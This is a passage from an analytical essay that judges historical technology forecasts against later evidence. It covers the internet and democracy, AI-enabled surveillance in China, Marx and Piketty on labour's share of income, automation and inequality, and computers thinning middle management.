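Supporters of this belief reasoned that the internet makes it easy to publish, read foreign news and organise. A government would have to either block it and lose the economic benefits or allow it and lose control of information. If the government allowed it, citizens would learn what their rulers had hidden, find others who agreed with them, and demand a say.

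US President Bill Clinton predicted on 8 March 2000 that "liberty will spread by cell phone and cable modem" (Clinton 2000, *Remarks at the Paul H. Nitze School of Advanced International Studies*). He was asking Congress for permanent normal trade relations with China, which was about to join the World Trade Organization. The number of internet addresses in China had risen from 2 million to 9 million in a year, and he expected more than 20 million by the end of 2000. He compared China's efforts to control the internet to trying to "nail Jell-O to the wall".

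Clinton partly hedged, saying that China's WTO membership would not create a free society overnight or guarantee political reform. Yet he also said that in a knowledge economy, innovation and political empowerment would "inevitably go hand in hand". He clearly predicted that citizens would gain power at the Communist Party's expense, but he gave no date. He was also trying to win a vote in Congress, which is a reason to discount his confidence.

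His forecast became harder to refute when he took China's crackdown on the internet as proof of how much the changes threatened the status quo. Burnham had treated American capitalists' hostility to the New Deal in the same way. A crackdown suggests that a government is worried, but it may also succeed, and the forecast depended on its failing.

Others shared Clinton's view. George W. Bush, campaigning to succeed him, had said in 1999 that freedom would spread if the internet took hold in China. After Egypt's president lost power in February 2011, Wael Ghonim, a Google executive who had helped organise the protests online, said that giving people the internet was enough to free a society.

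Some people doubted this prediction early on. *Who's afraid of the WTO?*, a 2001 commentary in The Japan Times, quoted Clinton's claim that high-tech companies would unleash "forces that no totalitarian operation can control" and noted that Fidel Castro was still in power even though Cuba had belonged to the WTO since 1995. It also raised the question of what China's leaders would think when they read Clinton's speech. This was a serious objection, because a government that knows what is expected to bring it down can take precautions.

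The economic half of Clinton's forecast for China largely came true. As state firms shrank, the government stopped being most people's employer, landlord and shopkeeper, as he had predicted, but the Communist Party kept its monopoly of power.

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) cites several studies that found that online communication supported protest movements and populist parties in a broad range of settings. But the army took power back in Egypt in 2013, and the elected president of Tunisia, where the Arab Spring uprisings had begun, suspended parliament in 2021. The internet made it easier to gather a crowd, but it helped much less with building a party, winning over an army or running a ministry.

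### How China adapted

China's government blocked many foreign sites and required domestic companies to delete posts, but kept the internet's commercial benefits. Beraja and colleagues note that Chinese censors have generally left online reports of local unrest alone, and that some researchers think the central government uses these reports to learn what local officials would rather hide.

Filters could explain only part of the result, because many people knew how to get around them. In an experiment published in 2019, the economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave university students in Beijing free access to the uncensored internet and followed them for 18 months. Access alone did not lead the students to read politically sensitive news.

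Chen and Yang also temporarily encouraged some students to visit foreign news sites. These students kept reading after the encouragement ended, and their knowledge, beliefs and political attitudes changed considerably. But they passed on only a little of what they learned to other students.

Clinton expected access to lead to knowledge, and knowledge to demands for freedom. His mistake was in the first step. The experiment supports a link between knowledge and attitudes, but access alone did not give most students that knowledge, because they did not look for foreign news. Elite students in one city don't represent all of China, though one might have expected them to be more curious about foreign news than most people.

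### The same argument in reverse

By 2018 the usual forecast was instead that technology would favor dictatorship. In *Why Technology Favors Tyranny*, the historian Harari (2018) described democracy and dictatorship as two ways of processing data. Democracies distribute information and decisions among many people and institutions, while dictatorships concentrate them. Harari argued that the Soviet economy lagged behind the American one partly because no central office could process everything fast enough with twentieth-century technology.

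AI could remove that handicap. Machine learning works better with more data, so a government that put complete records on a billion people into one database would get better algorithms than one that respected privacy and had partial records on a million. Harari concluded that AI "may soon swing the pendulum" towards dictatorship. This claim is more cautious than his title, and he gave no date more specific than "soon".

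He warned against expecting blockchain, the record-keeping technology behind cryptocurrencies, to disperse power. People had once hyped the internet as a technology that would free everyone from central control, he wrote, and now it was about to strengthen that control. The same warning applies to his own prediction, which also infers a type of government directly from a property of a technology.

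The main argument against Harari is that dictators suffer from bad information more than from slow processing. Soviet factory managers exaggerated their output because their careers depended on meeting the plan, and a faster computer in Moscow would have received the same exaggerated figures. Citizens who fear punishment hide their opinions too. Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2022 that AI could make the problem worse. An algorithm trained on what frightened people say and do will reproduce their pretence, and a ruler who trusts it has less reason to listen to anyone else.

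More data doesn't correct for people hiding their discontent. Suppose 60 percent of citizens are unhappy with the government, but only a third of those admit it. A survey of 1,000 people will then put discontent at about 20 percent, give or take 2.5 points. Records on a billion people would nearly eliminate the margin of error, but the estimate would still be 20 percent, so the ruler would be much more certain of a figure that is 40 points too low.

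Harari and his critics may both be right, because they are partly talking about different tasks. The police can find a protester using only his face, but the government needs people to speak honestly if it is to learn why he protested and how many others would like to join him. AI could therefore make a dictatorship better at arresting opponents while leaving it just as likely to adopt policies that create them. Such a regime might be calm for years and then face an unexpected crisis, and neither "AI strengthens dictators" nor "AI weakens dictators" would describe it well.

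### Facial recognition and unrest in China

The claim about arresting and deterring opponents is easier to test, and Beraja and colleagues tested it in China. They took 9,267 protests, political demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 from a database of news reports. They also searched nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for purchases from 7,837 companies that make facial-recognition AI. Police and other security agencies had signed 28,023 of the contracts with these companies.

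Police buy more AI after unrest, so comparing places could show more unrest where there is more AI, even if the AI reduced unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (an administrative area below the province) rose by one standard deviation, the police there bought about 0.2 standard deviations more AI in the following quarter. Purchases had risen only slightly before the unrest.

The researchers avoided this problem by using the weather, which police budgets can't affect. On days when there is unrest somewhere in China, local conditions such as thunder and rain affect whether it also breaks out in a particular place. The researchers tested whether weather that favours unrest had a smaller effect where the police already had more facial-recognition technology.

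It did. With an average amount of AI, a one-standard-deviation rise in favourable weather increased unrest by 0.9176 standard deviations. Each additional standard deviation of AI reduced that effect by 0.2265:

0.2265 ÷ 0.9176 ≈ 0.25

So the additional AI reduced the effect by about a quarter. The reduction was about half when police had also bought high-resolution cameras, but cameras without AI had no detectable effect.

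These figures make the size of the effect look much more certain than it is. With all the economic controls included, the reduction is about 28 percent, but the standard errors imply a 95 percent range from roughly 2 to 54 percent (treating the effect of the weather itself as known). The evidence that facial recognition reduced unrest at all is reasonably good.

Two checks make the result more believable. AI bought by banks, hospitals, schools and other public bodies outside the security services had no significant effect on unrest, so the result is probably not explained by well-run or technologically advanced places being calmer. Past unrest also did not make a place less sensitive to the weather. However, police with better technology might also be better at keeping unrest out of the news. Beraja and colleagues found similar numbers of events in data from Radio Free Asia, a US-funded broadcaster,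 and similar results for protests, demands and threats, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't fully rule it out.

The study also found that repression helped the industry. A company produced about 10 more software products, an increase of 48.6 percent, in the two years after its first security contract in an area with recent unrest, and it became three times as likely to start exporting. Some of the new software was for commercial customers. This could become a cycle in which unrest leads to purchases, purchases lead to better technology, and better technology helps the police control unrest.

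But the researchers say they do not think China's political stability rests mainly on AI, at least not yet. The Communist Party had governed for more than sixty years before the first contract in the data. In November 2022, after years of heavy investment in surveillance, protests against covid restrictions broke out in several large cities, and the government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks. The technology may prevent some unrest, but it has not made protest impossible.

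### From Chinese prefectures to the world

Worldwide figures seem to fit Harari's forecast. The V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg, which uses expert ratings to measure democracy, counted 91 autocracies and 88 democracies at the end of 2024. Autocracies had last outnumbered democracies more than twenty years earlier.

AI can't have started the global decline in political rights and civil liberties. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates both, recorded a decline every year from 2006 to 2024, and facial recognition became accurate enough for mass surveillance only in the 2010s. AI might have made the later years worse. To show that, a researcher would need to know what would have happened in the same countries without AI, which counting autocracies can't reveal.

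Nor is it enough to compare countries that bought surveillance AI with countries that did not. Consider 60 imaginary countries, half of them buyers:

| | Shaky democracies that declined | Stable democracies that declined | All that declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought AI | 8 of 20 (40%) | 1 of 10 (10%) | 9 of 30 (30%) |
| Did not buy | 4 of 10 (40%) | 2 of 20 (10%) | 6 of 30 (20%) |

In this example, the democracies that bought AI declined 50% more often than the others, even though AI had no effect, because unstable democracies were more likely to buy it. The weather comparison in China avoided this problem, but a similar comparison is hard to find for whole countries.

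It is also hard to predict from the Chinese result whether a government will survive, because dictators usually lose power to insiders rather than protesters. The political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders removed 205 of them in coups, 32 fell to popular uprisings, and 30 gave way to public pressure for democracy. If surveillance had prevented half of the uprisings and half of the concessions, it would have saved 31 of the 303, about one in ten.

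A larger effect would have to involve the generals and officials who carry out coups. AI could help a ruler watch them or, as Stead and Hobbs fear, do without them. But somebody has to run the surveillance system, and a security chief who sees everyone's messages, including the ruler's, is in a good position to organise a coup.

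## Owners of capital against workers

Karl Marx's sentence about mills named the class that would rule under each technology. In *Capital*, whose first volume appeared in 1867, he later predicted how capitalists and workers would divide what they produced. *The Rise and Decline of General Laws of Capitalism*, by the economists Acemoglu and Robinson (2015), compares three of these predictions with what happened.

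Marx gave a mechanism for each prediction. Wages would stay low because a "reserve army" of unemployed people could replace any worker who asked for more. The rate of profit (profit as a percentage of the capital invested) would fall because Marx thought only labour created new value, and capitalists kept spending more on machines and relatively less on labour. Industry would concentrate because large firms could produce more cheaply than small ones and would absorb them.

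| Marx's prediction | What happened |
|---|---|
| Real wages (wages adjusted for prices) stagnate, or, in a weaker form, labour's share of national income falls | British real wages had already been rising for about two decades. Labour's share fell to under half by 1870, then rose to two-thirds in the twentieth century |
| The rate of profit falls | In Britain it rose to about 25 percent around 1870, fell back to about 20 percent and stayed there until the First World War |
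| Industry becomes more concentrated | American industry did until about 1900, and then the trend reversed |

Scholars disagree about what Marx predicted for wages. Mark Blaug held that Marx always expected real wages to rise, but more slowly than productivity. Duncan Foley argues that Marx first predicted stagnant wages, then retreated to predicting a falling labour share once he realised that British wages were rising. If Foley is right, Marx weakened his prediction after the evidence had contradicted it. Even the weaker version was badly timed, since labour's share began to recover soon after he published it.

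Acemoglu and Robinson think Marx's predictions failed mostly because he ignored how technology changes as an economy develops, and how institutions and politics shape markets, prices and technology. In Britain, new technology greatly increased the demand for workers, and Parliament extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884. Parliament also set up factory inspectors in 1833, and in 1846 it removed the tariffs that kept bread expensive. In 1847 it limited women and teenagers in textile mills to ten hours a day, and in 1875 it abolished the laws that required workers to obey their employers.

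The economist David Ricardo made a similar mistake fifty years before Marx. He predicted in 1817, when British rents were rising fast, that landowners would take an ever larger share of national income. Their share soon began to fall, and from the 1870s real rents fell for about sixty years. Both men treated a trend of their own time as a law, as Orwell later accused Burnham of doing.

### The trusts

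For a while, Marx's prediction about concentration held up best in the United States. By the end of the 1890s, companies such as Standard Oil, Du Pont and Eastman Kodak dominated the American economy, and several had captured more than 70 percent of their markets. People called these combinations trusts because the owners of competing companies had handed their shares to a single board of trustees. An observer in 1900 could reasonably have counted them as a success for Marx's prediction.

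Farmers, workers and small-business owners resented the trusts' power and the fortunes of their owners, and they could vote. Congress passed the Interstate Commerce Act in 1887 and the Sherman Antitrust Act in 1890, and in the early twentieth century the government used these laws against Du Pont, American Tobacco and the railway company Northern Securities. The government broke up Standard Oil in 1911. Congress introduced a federal income tax in 1913, then passed a stronger antitrust law and created the Federal Trade Commission in 1914. Acemoglu and Robinson cite research showing that industrial concentration then fell, and that it changed little in the decades after the Second World War.

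Counter-reactions occur because a trend harms people who still have the means to resist it, and harms more of them the further it goes. A theory that follows only the original mechanism can be right for decades and then fail, even if its economics are correct.

The timing of counter-reactions is no easier to predict than that of the trends they oppose. The largest wave of American mergers came after the Sherman Act of 1890, partly because the Supreme Court ruled in 1895 that the act did not cover a company with nearly all of the country's sugar refining. Someone who predicted in 1890 that the law would end the trusts would have seen concentration rise for another decade. Competition, as well as politics, later reduced concentration. By the time the Supreme Court ordered Standard Oil's breakup in 1911, the company's share of refining had already fallen from around 90 percent to below two-thirds,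 as rivals grew by using new oilfields in Texas and elsewhere.

Breaking up a company also lowers its market share more than it hurts its owners. If a firm with 70 percent of a market is split into seven equal firms, their contribution to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) of market concentration falls from 4,900 points (70²) to 700 (7 × 10²). But Standard Oil's shareholders received shares in each of its successors, and John D. Rockefeller became richer after the break-up because those shares rose. The theory that industry would concentrate failed, even though the owners of industry did very well.

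Not every country reacted as the United States did. In Mexico, inequality kept rising under the dictator Porfirio Díaz until revolution broke out in 1910. Acemoglu and Robinson use the contrast to show that politics decides the outcome, but it also shows that forecasting the outcome with their approach would have been difficult. In their framework, political and economic institutions affect each other and chance events play a part. They say that similar economic developments can produce very different responses.

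### Piketty's laws

The French economist Thomas Piketty took up Marx's question again in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), with far better data. He starts from two equations:

capital share = rate of return × (capital ÷ national income)

capital ÷ national income = saving rate ÷ growth rate

Suppose, for illustration, that people save 12 percent of national income, the economy grows by 2 percent a year and capital earns 5 percent. Capital is then worth 12 ÷ 2 = 6 years of income, and its owners receive 5 × 6 = 30 percent of national income. If growth slows to 1 percent and nothing else changes, capital is worth 12 years of income and the owners' share doubles to 60 percent. But if doubling the stock of capital cut its return in half, their share would stay at 30 percent.

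Piketty's best-known claim is that inherited wealth tends to grow faster than everyone else's earnings when the return on capital, r, is greater than the growth rate, g. A fortune that earns 5 percent a year and reinvests everything grows more than elevenfold in fifty years, while incomes that grow by 1.5 percent a year roughly double.

Acemoglu and Robinson tested Piketty's prediction that the richest 1 percent receive a larger share of income when r − g, the return on capital minus the rate of economic growth, is larger. They used data from up to 28 countries, some of it going back to the 1870s, and controlled for lasting differences between countries and for changes common to all of them. When they assumed one world rate of return, or used the yields on government bonds, the relationship was mostly negative, the opposite of the prediction. When they estimated the return on capital from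 production data, the sign varied and the main estimates were not statistically significant.

The test is weakest over long periods, which matter most for Piketty's theory because fortunes pull away over generations. The test for 20-year periods that used the estimated return on capital had only 61 observations. It gave a positive coefficient of 0.238 with a standard error of 0.164, which implies a 95 percent range from about −0.08 to 0.56. This result doesn't support Piketty, but it can't rule out an effect in his favour. Acemoglu and Robinson describe the evidence as tentative and accept that a higher return on capital probably pushes towards inequality, though they think other forces matter more.

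"The Rise and Decline of General Laws of Capitalism" uses Sweden and South Africa to show that similar trends in top incomes need not reflect a general law. In both countries, the top 1 percent's share of income fell for most of the twentieth century and began rising again towards its end. Yet apartheid South Africa was becoming one of the most unequal countries in the world while its top share fell. The Native Land Act of 1913 had left 7 percent of the land to black people, who were about 59 percent of the population, and white incomes per person rose from about 11 times black incomes in 1911 to about 14 times in 1970. The top share fell partly because the law protected white workers from black competition, and their high wages reduced profits.

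Sweden became more equal for different reasons. The top tax rate rose from about 10 percent in 1910 to 60 percent by 1940, and union membership grew from around a tenth of the workforce to more than half. Piketty emphasises the destruction of capital in the two world wars, but Sweden was neutral in both. However, Acemoglu and Robinson admit that the top share has recently risen in almost all rich countries, and that the likely causes, such as globalisation and larger corporations, lie outside their framework. National politics alone can't easily explain a rise in so many places at once.

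Piketty replied in the same issue of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. He wrote that he did not regard r > g as the only or even the primary tool for explaining the past or forecasting this century, and that institutions and political shocks had played a major role. In his view, a larger gap between r and g amplifies wealth inequality but does little to explain inequality of pay, which caused most of the rise in American top incomes after 1980. That is a fair objection to the regressions, since the income of the top 1 percent includes salaries.

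The reply makes the theory more believable but less useful as a forecast. Piketty writes in the book that r > g "sums up the overall logic of my conclusions", but if politics can override it, then predicting inequality in 2050 requires predicting politics. Piketty's own work has moved toward politics. *Capital in the 21st Century, Ten Years Later* (Piketty, 2025) traces that work as far as *A History of Political Conflict*, a study of French elections he wrote with Julia Cagé.

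### Which year to judge Marx in

Acemoglu and Robinson judged Marx's prediction of a falling labour share mainly on British figures up to the twentieth century. Since about 1980 the share has fallen again in most countries. Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman estimated in 2014 that workers' share of what companies produce fell worldwide from around 64 to 59 percent between 1975 and 2012.

In the United States, most of the fall came later, after 2000. In late 1960, workers in businesses outside farming received 66.2 percent of what those businesses produced (Phillips 2026, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*). The share was still 63.9 percent at the start of 2000 (Popular Information, *a new low for american workers*). It then fell steeply, stayed mostly between 54 and 57 percent from 2010, and reached 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026.

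Marx's prediction looked right in Britain in 1870, wrong in most rich countries in 1960, and right again in the United States in 2026. Because he gave no date, his defenders and critics can each choose a year that supports their view.

A correct direction doesn't establish the mechanism either. GDN Online lists weaker unions and globalisation among the causes of the decline in labour's share of American income. Karabarbounis and Neiman attributed about half of the global decline to cheaper machines and computers, which led companies to replace workers. Other economists have traced the rising capital share to housing, but housing can't explain much of the change in the American series, which leaves out owner-occupied homes. Marx's reserve army of unemployed workers fits 2026 even less well. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy*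 (2026) appeared beside a report that new claims for unemployment benefits had fallen to their lowest level in decades.

The figures that now support Marx's prediction about wages also count, at least for the present, against his prediction that the rate of profit would fall. In *Labour's share*, the Marxist economist Roberts (2026) calculates that the ratio of American profits to wages has never been so high, and that this has helped to raise the rate of profit. Marx knew that higher profits per worker could offset the falling rate of profit for a time.

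### How easily machines replace workers

Whether owners gain by accumulating capital depends mainly on how well capital can do the work of people. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, here called s: the percentage by which firms increase capital per worker when labour becomes 1 percent more expensive relative to capital. Let K be the amount of capital and L the amount of labour. If technology stays fixed and competition sets wages and returns, then

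capital income ÷ labour income is proportional to (K/L)^((s − 1)/s)

When the capital stock K grows, there are more machines, but each one earns less. If s, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, is above one, the increase in machines outweighs the lower return on each, and capital's share of income rises. If s is below one, capital's share falls. If s is exactly one, the share stays the same.

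Start with a capital share of one third, so that capital earns half as much as labour, and quadruple the capital per worker:

- With s = 2, the ratio becomes 0.5 × 4^(1/2) = 1, so capital receives 50 percent.
- With s = 0.5, the ratio becomes 0.5 × 4^(−1) = 0.125, so capital receives 0.125 ÷ 1.125 ≈ 11 percent.

The same accumulation therefore makes owners dominant in one economy and marginal in the other. The formula also shows how little the direction tells us about timing. For capital to receive 90 percent of income, the ratio has to reach 9, which is 18 times its starting value:

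| s | Capital share after K/L quadruples | Increase in K/L needed for a 90 percent share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11% | None is enough: the share falls |
| 1 | 33% | None is enough: the share stays the same |
| 1.25 | 40% | About 1.9 million times |
| 2 | 50% | 324 times |
| 5 | 60% | About 37 times |

If capital per worker grows by 3 percent a year, capital's share of income takes about 196 years to reach 90 percent when s, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, is 2, and about 489 years when s is 1.25. If robots that build robots raised that growth to 30 percent a year, the economy with s = 2 would need only 22 years. Two forecasters could therefore agree that s is above one and that nearly all income will eventually go to owners of capital, but disagree by centuries about when.

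Most evidence suggests that s is below one. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which finds that capital does not easily replace labour in the American economy. Karabarbounis and Neiman, by contrast, estimate s at about 1.25. If s is below one, accumulating capital should have raised labour's share, so something else must have lowered it. One candidate is technology, which the formula holds fixed. A new machine can take over a task that only people could do before, and workers then lose income even if machines are poor substitutes for them in everything else.

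### When people are no longer the bottleneck

In their December 2025 essay, Trammell and Patel accept the standard view that Piketty was wrong about the past because s, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, was below one. Their argument about hammers and robots amounts to the claim that full automation would push s above one.

The theory predicts opposite things before and after full automation. As long as people remain a bottleneck for some important goods and services, Trammell and Patel expect demand for labour to soar, and labour's share of income could even rise. That share would fall towards zero only once AI did all work, and an AI that did nearly all of it might make the remaining human tasks very well paid.

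Trammell and Patel also explain why capital income would be so unequal. The Gini coefficient is 0.42 for American incomes but 0.75 for wealth. If all income went to capital and everyone owned the same mix of assets, income would become as unequal as wealth is now. But poorer households mostly own homes, which would gain little from automation, and 42 percent of Americans own no shares. Private companies, which ordinary savers can rarely invest in, now hold 19 percent of American corporate capital, up from 8 percent in 2000. They suggest that the Gini coefficient for income might settle around 0.95. The highest recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. It would settle at 0.95 only if everyone saved at the same rate, earned the same return, paid the same tax rate and avoided large losses. Rich people tend to save more and earn higher returns, so inequality might keep growing.

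Trammell and Patel conclude that only a global and highly progressive tax on capital could then prevent extreme inequality. Albrecht disputes both this and their claim that labour's share will go to zero. The tax claim is easier to compare with history, which counts against it. Sweden reduced inequality mostly on its own, through taxes, unions and wage bargaining. Trammell and Patel can answer that Swedish unions had power because employers needed workers, and that capital now moves abroad more easily. The first answer is much stronger, because it implies that automating jobs could also remove the counter-reaction to inequality.

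### When rulers no longer need workers

*The Intelligence Curse* (2025), by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, turns that worry into a theory modelled on the resource curse, the tendency of some oil-rich states to neglect and repress their citizens. A government funded by taxes on wages needs its people to be healthy, educated and reasonably content, while one funded by oil needs only the wells and enough soldiers to guard them. Drago and Laine argue that AI able to replace most workers would give every government and large company an income like oil revenue. They expect companies to automate from the bottom, first hiring fewer juniors and then replacing more senior staff. Once people no longer produce anything powerful actors need, those actors have little reason to invest in them.

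Drago and Laine tie the curse to the arrival of such AI, not to a particular year, and they don't consider it inevitable. Norway already had a strong democracy when it found oil, and it spends the oil money on its citizens.

The weakest part of the theory is its reliance on the resource curse, the idea that oil and mineral wealth tends to produce dictatorship. In 2011 the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods, in some cases from before they had any oil, and found no such general tendency. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that the curse does appear from the 1970s, when many governments took control of their oil from foreign companies. If they are right, the effect depends on who receives the income. Income from AI now goes mostly to private companies, and their governments still have to tax it, so today's arrangement is less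 like Saudi Arabia than the analogy suggests. The analogy would fit much better if a government took over its AI industry.

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and five co-authors go further, arguing that even the owners of capital can lose. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well partly because they needed people to run. Companies needed workers and customers, states needed taxpayers and soldiers, and culture needed people to create and spread it. As AI takes over these roles, each institution can drift away from human interests. A company that keeps people in charge of decisions loses business to one that doesn't, and a country that restrains its companies falls behind its rivals. Wealthy companies can then buy political influence and weaken the rules that held them back. None of this requires a plan or an AI rebellion. The paper gives no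 date. Its argument depends mainly on AI becoming a competitive replacement for people in almost every role, which could happen one role at a time.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued in a comment on the forum LessWrong that the theory's predicted outcome is implausible if developers learn, at little extra cost, to build AI systems that reliably do what their users intend, because people would then have capable AI advisers that could warn them in time to act. He worried more about a small group using such systems to seize power.

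Even with good advice, a manager who knows exactly where competition is leading can be unable to stop it alone. Americans in the 1890s had the same problem with the trusts, and they solved it through elections and courts. So the disagreement is largely about whether voters keep their influence once nobody needs their work. There are few historical cases, but Acemoglu and Robinson describe a discouraging one in medieval Venice, where the richest families used their wealth to shut others out of politics and then changed the law to keep newcomers out of the most profitable trade.

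### The figures for 2026

The Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Productivity and Costs* (2026), put the American labour share at 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. In the third quarter, according to the Bureau's *Nonfarm Business Sector* series, the share was 1.6 percent lower than a year earlier, a fall of a little under one percentage point. Employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6 percent of all income in the economy that quarter, International Business Times reports, and 2026 may be the first year since records began in 1929 in which they make up less than half. This measure is lower than the Bureau's partly because it leaves out the self-employed.

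Hourly pay rose by 3.7 percent over the year to the second quarter but fell by 0.1 percent after inflation, while output per hour rose by 2.2 percent. These figures fit even the strong form of Marx's law, but one year is far too little to test a claim about capitalism in general, especially when a burst of inflation can lower real pay until wages catch up.

Owners also don't gain everything that workers lose. The other 47.2 percent of output includes depreciation, taxes on production, interest and rent as well as profit (Nordqvist, 2026, *U.S. businesses produced more per hour*). Companies that buy huge numbers of chips and replace them every few years have high depreciation, which can lower labour's share without making anyone richer. But profit per unit of output at American companies outside finance did rise by 17.8 percent over the same year.

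AI can explain only a small part of the long decline in workers' share of US income. Workers have lost roughly 11 points since 2000, about 7 to 10 of them before companies began selling capable language models. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, argues that even the recent productivity gains predate AI (Roytburg 2026, *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*).

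Growth figures are a better test of Trammell and Patel's theory than the labour share. They argue that if labour stopped being a bottleneck, capital could multiply on its own and each advance in technology could raise the growth rate permanently. American productivity has grown by 2.1 percent a year since the end of 2019, the same as its average since 1947. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports a faster annual rate for that quarter, but single quarters vary widely. Labour is still a bottleneck, so the record low in its share neither confirms nor refutes the theory.

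Drago and Laine's prediction about junior staff is easier to check, and it has some support. In 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used American payroll records to study workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Their employment had fallen by 13 percent relative to that of less exposed workers since late 2022, while older workers in the same occupations kept their jobs. Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026) quotes Michael Barr, a governor of the US central bank, as seeing "relatively little displacement" so far in November 2026, but signs that AI may replace labour in some sectors, especially younger and less experienced workers. This evidence fits the first step of the intelligence curse, but it also fits a much milder story in which companies train fewer beginners and later regret it. It doesn't yet show whether governments will stop investing in their citizens.

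Barr would not predict who will gain. He said that if AI companies keep competing, their product could become a cheap commodity that helps small businesses. If a few of them win, more income could flow to their owners, and labour's share could fall further. According to Reuters, a backlash against the rapid building of AI infrastructure partly decided the midterm elections earlier that month. At least in the United States, people alarmed by the trend can still punish politicians for it, as they could in the time of the trusts. But Drago, Laine and Kulveit's group expect that power to fade only after AI has replaced most workers, so an election in 2026 can't show that they are wrong.

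## Computers, AI and middle managers

In 1941, Burnham predicted that managers would become the ruling class. In 1958, Harold Leavitt and Thomas Whisler predicted that computers would push many managers out of their jobs. Leavitt was a psychologist at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, and Whisler taught business at the University of Chicago. Their *Harvard Business Review* article, "Management in the 1980's", also introduced the term "information technology".

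Middle managers work between the executives who set policy and the supervisors who direct daily operations. *The Impact of Information Technology on Middle Managers* (Pinsonneault and Kraemer, 1993) sets out the reasoning behind the forecast. On this reasoning, middle managers mostly passed reports up and instructions down, which a computer could do instead. Top managers could then bypass them and take back delegated decisions.

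Leavitt and Whisler predicted that most of the middle managers who remained would sink into routine jobs close to the shop floor, while a few would rise into creative work at the top. The organisation chart would change from a pyramid to an hourglass. According to Crowston and Malone (1987), in *Information Technology and Work Organization*, they expected the amount a job changed to depend on how easily a company could measure its results, how much economic pressure the company was under, and how readily people accepted having their work programmed.

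Leavitt and Whisler predicted the direction of change, the decade it would happen in and who would gain from it, but not how many managers would go. Orwell complained that Burnham merely extended whatever was happening at the time. That complaint doesn't apply to Leavitt and Whisler, because in 1958 large American companies were decentralising and hiring many middle managers, the opposite of what they predicted.

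### Thirty years of changing verdicts

For a long time the forecast looked foolish. In *From Middle Management to Knowledge Organization*, the management writer Peter Drucker recalled that experts in the 1950s had expected middle management to disappear by 1980. "Very few predictions have been disproven so fast and so completely," he wrote. Just as the experts were publicising their prediction, a boom in middle management began that lasted twenty years.

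Leavitt himself conceded part of this in about 1966, when he and Klahr wrote in *Tasks, Organization Structures, and Computer Programs* that "certainly middle line managers have not been swept away", while noting that 1966 was not 1986. They also noticed that companies were centralising information more clearly than decisions, a distinction the 1958 mechanism had missed. Some executives used the central data to make more decisions themselves, but elsewhere people at every level used it to make the same decisions as before, or more of them.

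In *Implications of Changes in Information Technology for Corporate Strategy*, the MIT researchers Scott Morton and Rockart (1983) looked back over almost 25 years and found little published evidence that Leavitt and Whisler had been right. They thought this was because companies had used their first computers for accounting, and later ones for stock control and orders, and faster paperwork gave nobody a reason to reorganise. Systems that supplied information to managers were only just arriving.

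By 1988 admirers were calling the 1958 article visionary. Companies had been cutting managers for several years, and by one estimate had lost more than a million managers and staff professionals since 1979. Even Drucker had changed his mind, arguing in *The Coming of the New Organization* that information technology "demands the shift" to a flatter company. He expected the typical large business to have no more than a third as many managers in twenty years. Pinsonneault and Kraemer later reported his forecast as a cut of over 60 percent within a decade, half the time he had allowed. American employers had more managers in 2008 than in 1988, although Drucker's claim was only about large companies.

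The early critics were hasty to judge a forecast about the 1980s before that decade arrived. Its admirers were hasty too, because the number of managers can fall for reasons unrelated to computers.

### What thinned the middle

Pinsonneault and Kraemer cite a 1988 estimate that information technology had eliminated about two million American middle-management jobs, almost a third of the total. Another estimate put the number of manager and staff professional jobs lost since 1979, for any reason, at about half that. In Britain, a 1991 article blamed technology for most of the recent job cuts at several large companies, including 11,000 at the bank NatWest. Britain was then in a recession, which would have led banks to cut jobs anyway.

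Sometimes companies cut managers before they brought in the computers. One large oil company cut its management by 40 percent in a restructuring, and within weeks its president asked for a better control system. The resulting software did the work of scores of analysts and middle managers. It may have allowed the company to operate without them, but it can't have been the original reason for the cuts.

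Foreign competition was another cause. *Information Technology and the New Organization* (Rockart and Short, 1988) draws on a fourteen-month study of sixteen major companies. It describes cuts in staff and management layers as increasingly important wherever foreign rivals with cheaper labour were becoming dominant. It also finds that three decades of research on computers and hierarchy had produced no general conclusion.

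The economists Raghuram Rajan and Julie Wulf later measured the flattening among large American firms, using a pay survey of more than 300 companies from 1986 to 1999. The companies had an average of almost 50,000 employees. The average number of managers reporting directly to the chief executive rose from four to seven, according to NBER's *The Flattening of Corporate Management*. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Flattening Corporation* reports that the number of levels between the chief executive and division heads fell by more than a quarter. These figures cover only the top of the hierarchy, since division heads are well above most middle managers.

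Wulf and Maria Guadalupe then looked for a cause and emphasised competition rather than computers. After a free-trade agreement between the United States and Canada took effect in 1989, American firms that faced a larger increase in competition flattened their hierarchies more.

Leavitt and Whisler expected specialist staff near the top to gain power, and that part of their 1958 forecast does fit these firms. Guadalupe, Li and Wulf (2012) found in *Who Lives in the C-Suite* that most of the additional people reporting to chief executives were functional managers, such as heads of finance or marketing, rather than general managers who each ran one of the firm's businesses. The added specialists suggest that some decisions also moved to headquarters, though a reporting line doesn't show who decides.

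### Who controls the computers

Pinsonneault and Kraemer reviewed sixteen studies of whether computers reduce the number of middle managers. Seven pointed to fewer managers and nine to more. Only eight directly examined the number of managers or management levels, and these split four to four. The others inferred the effect from changes in managers' work or authority. Hardly any study defined "middle manager".

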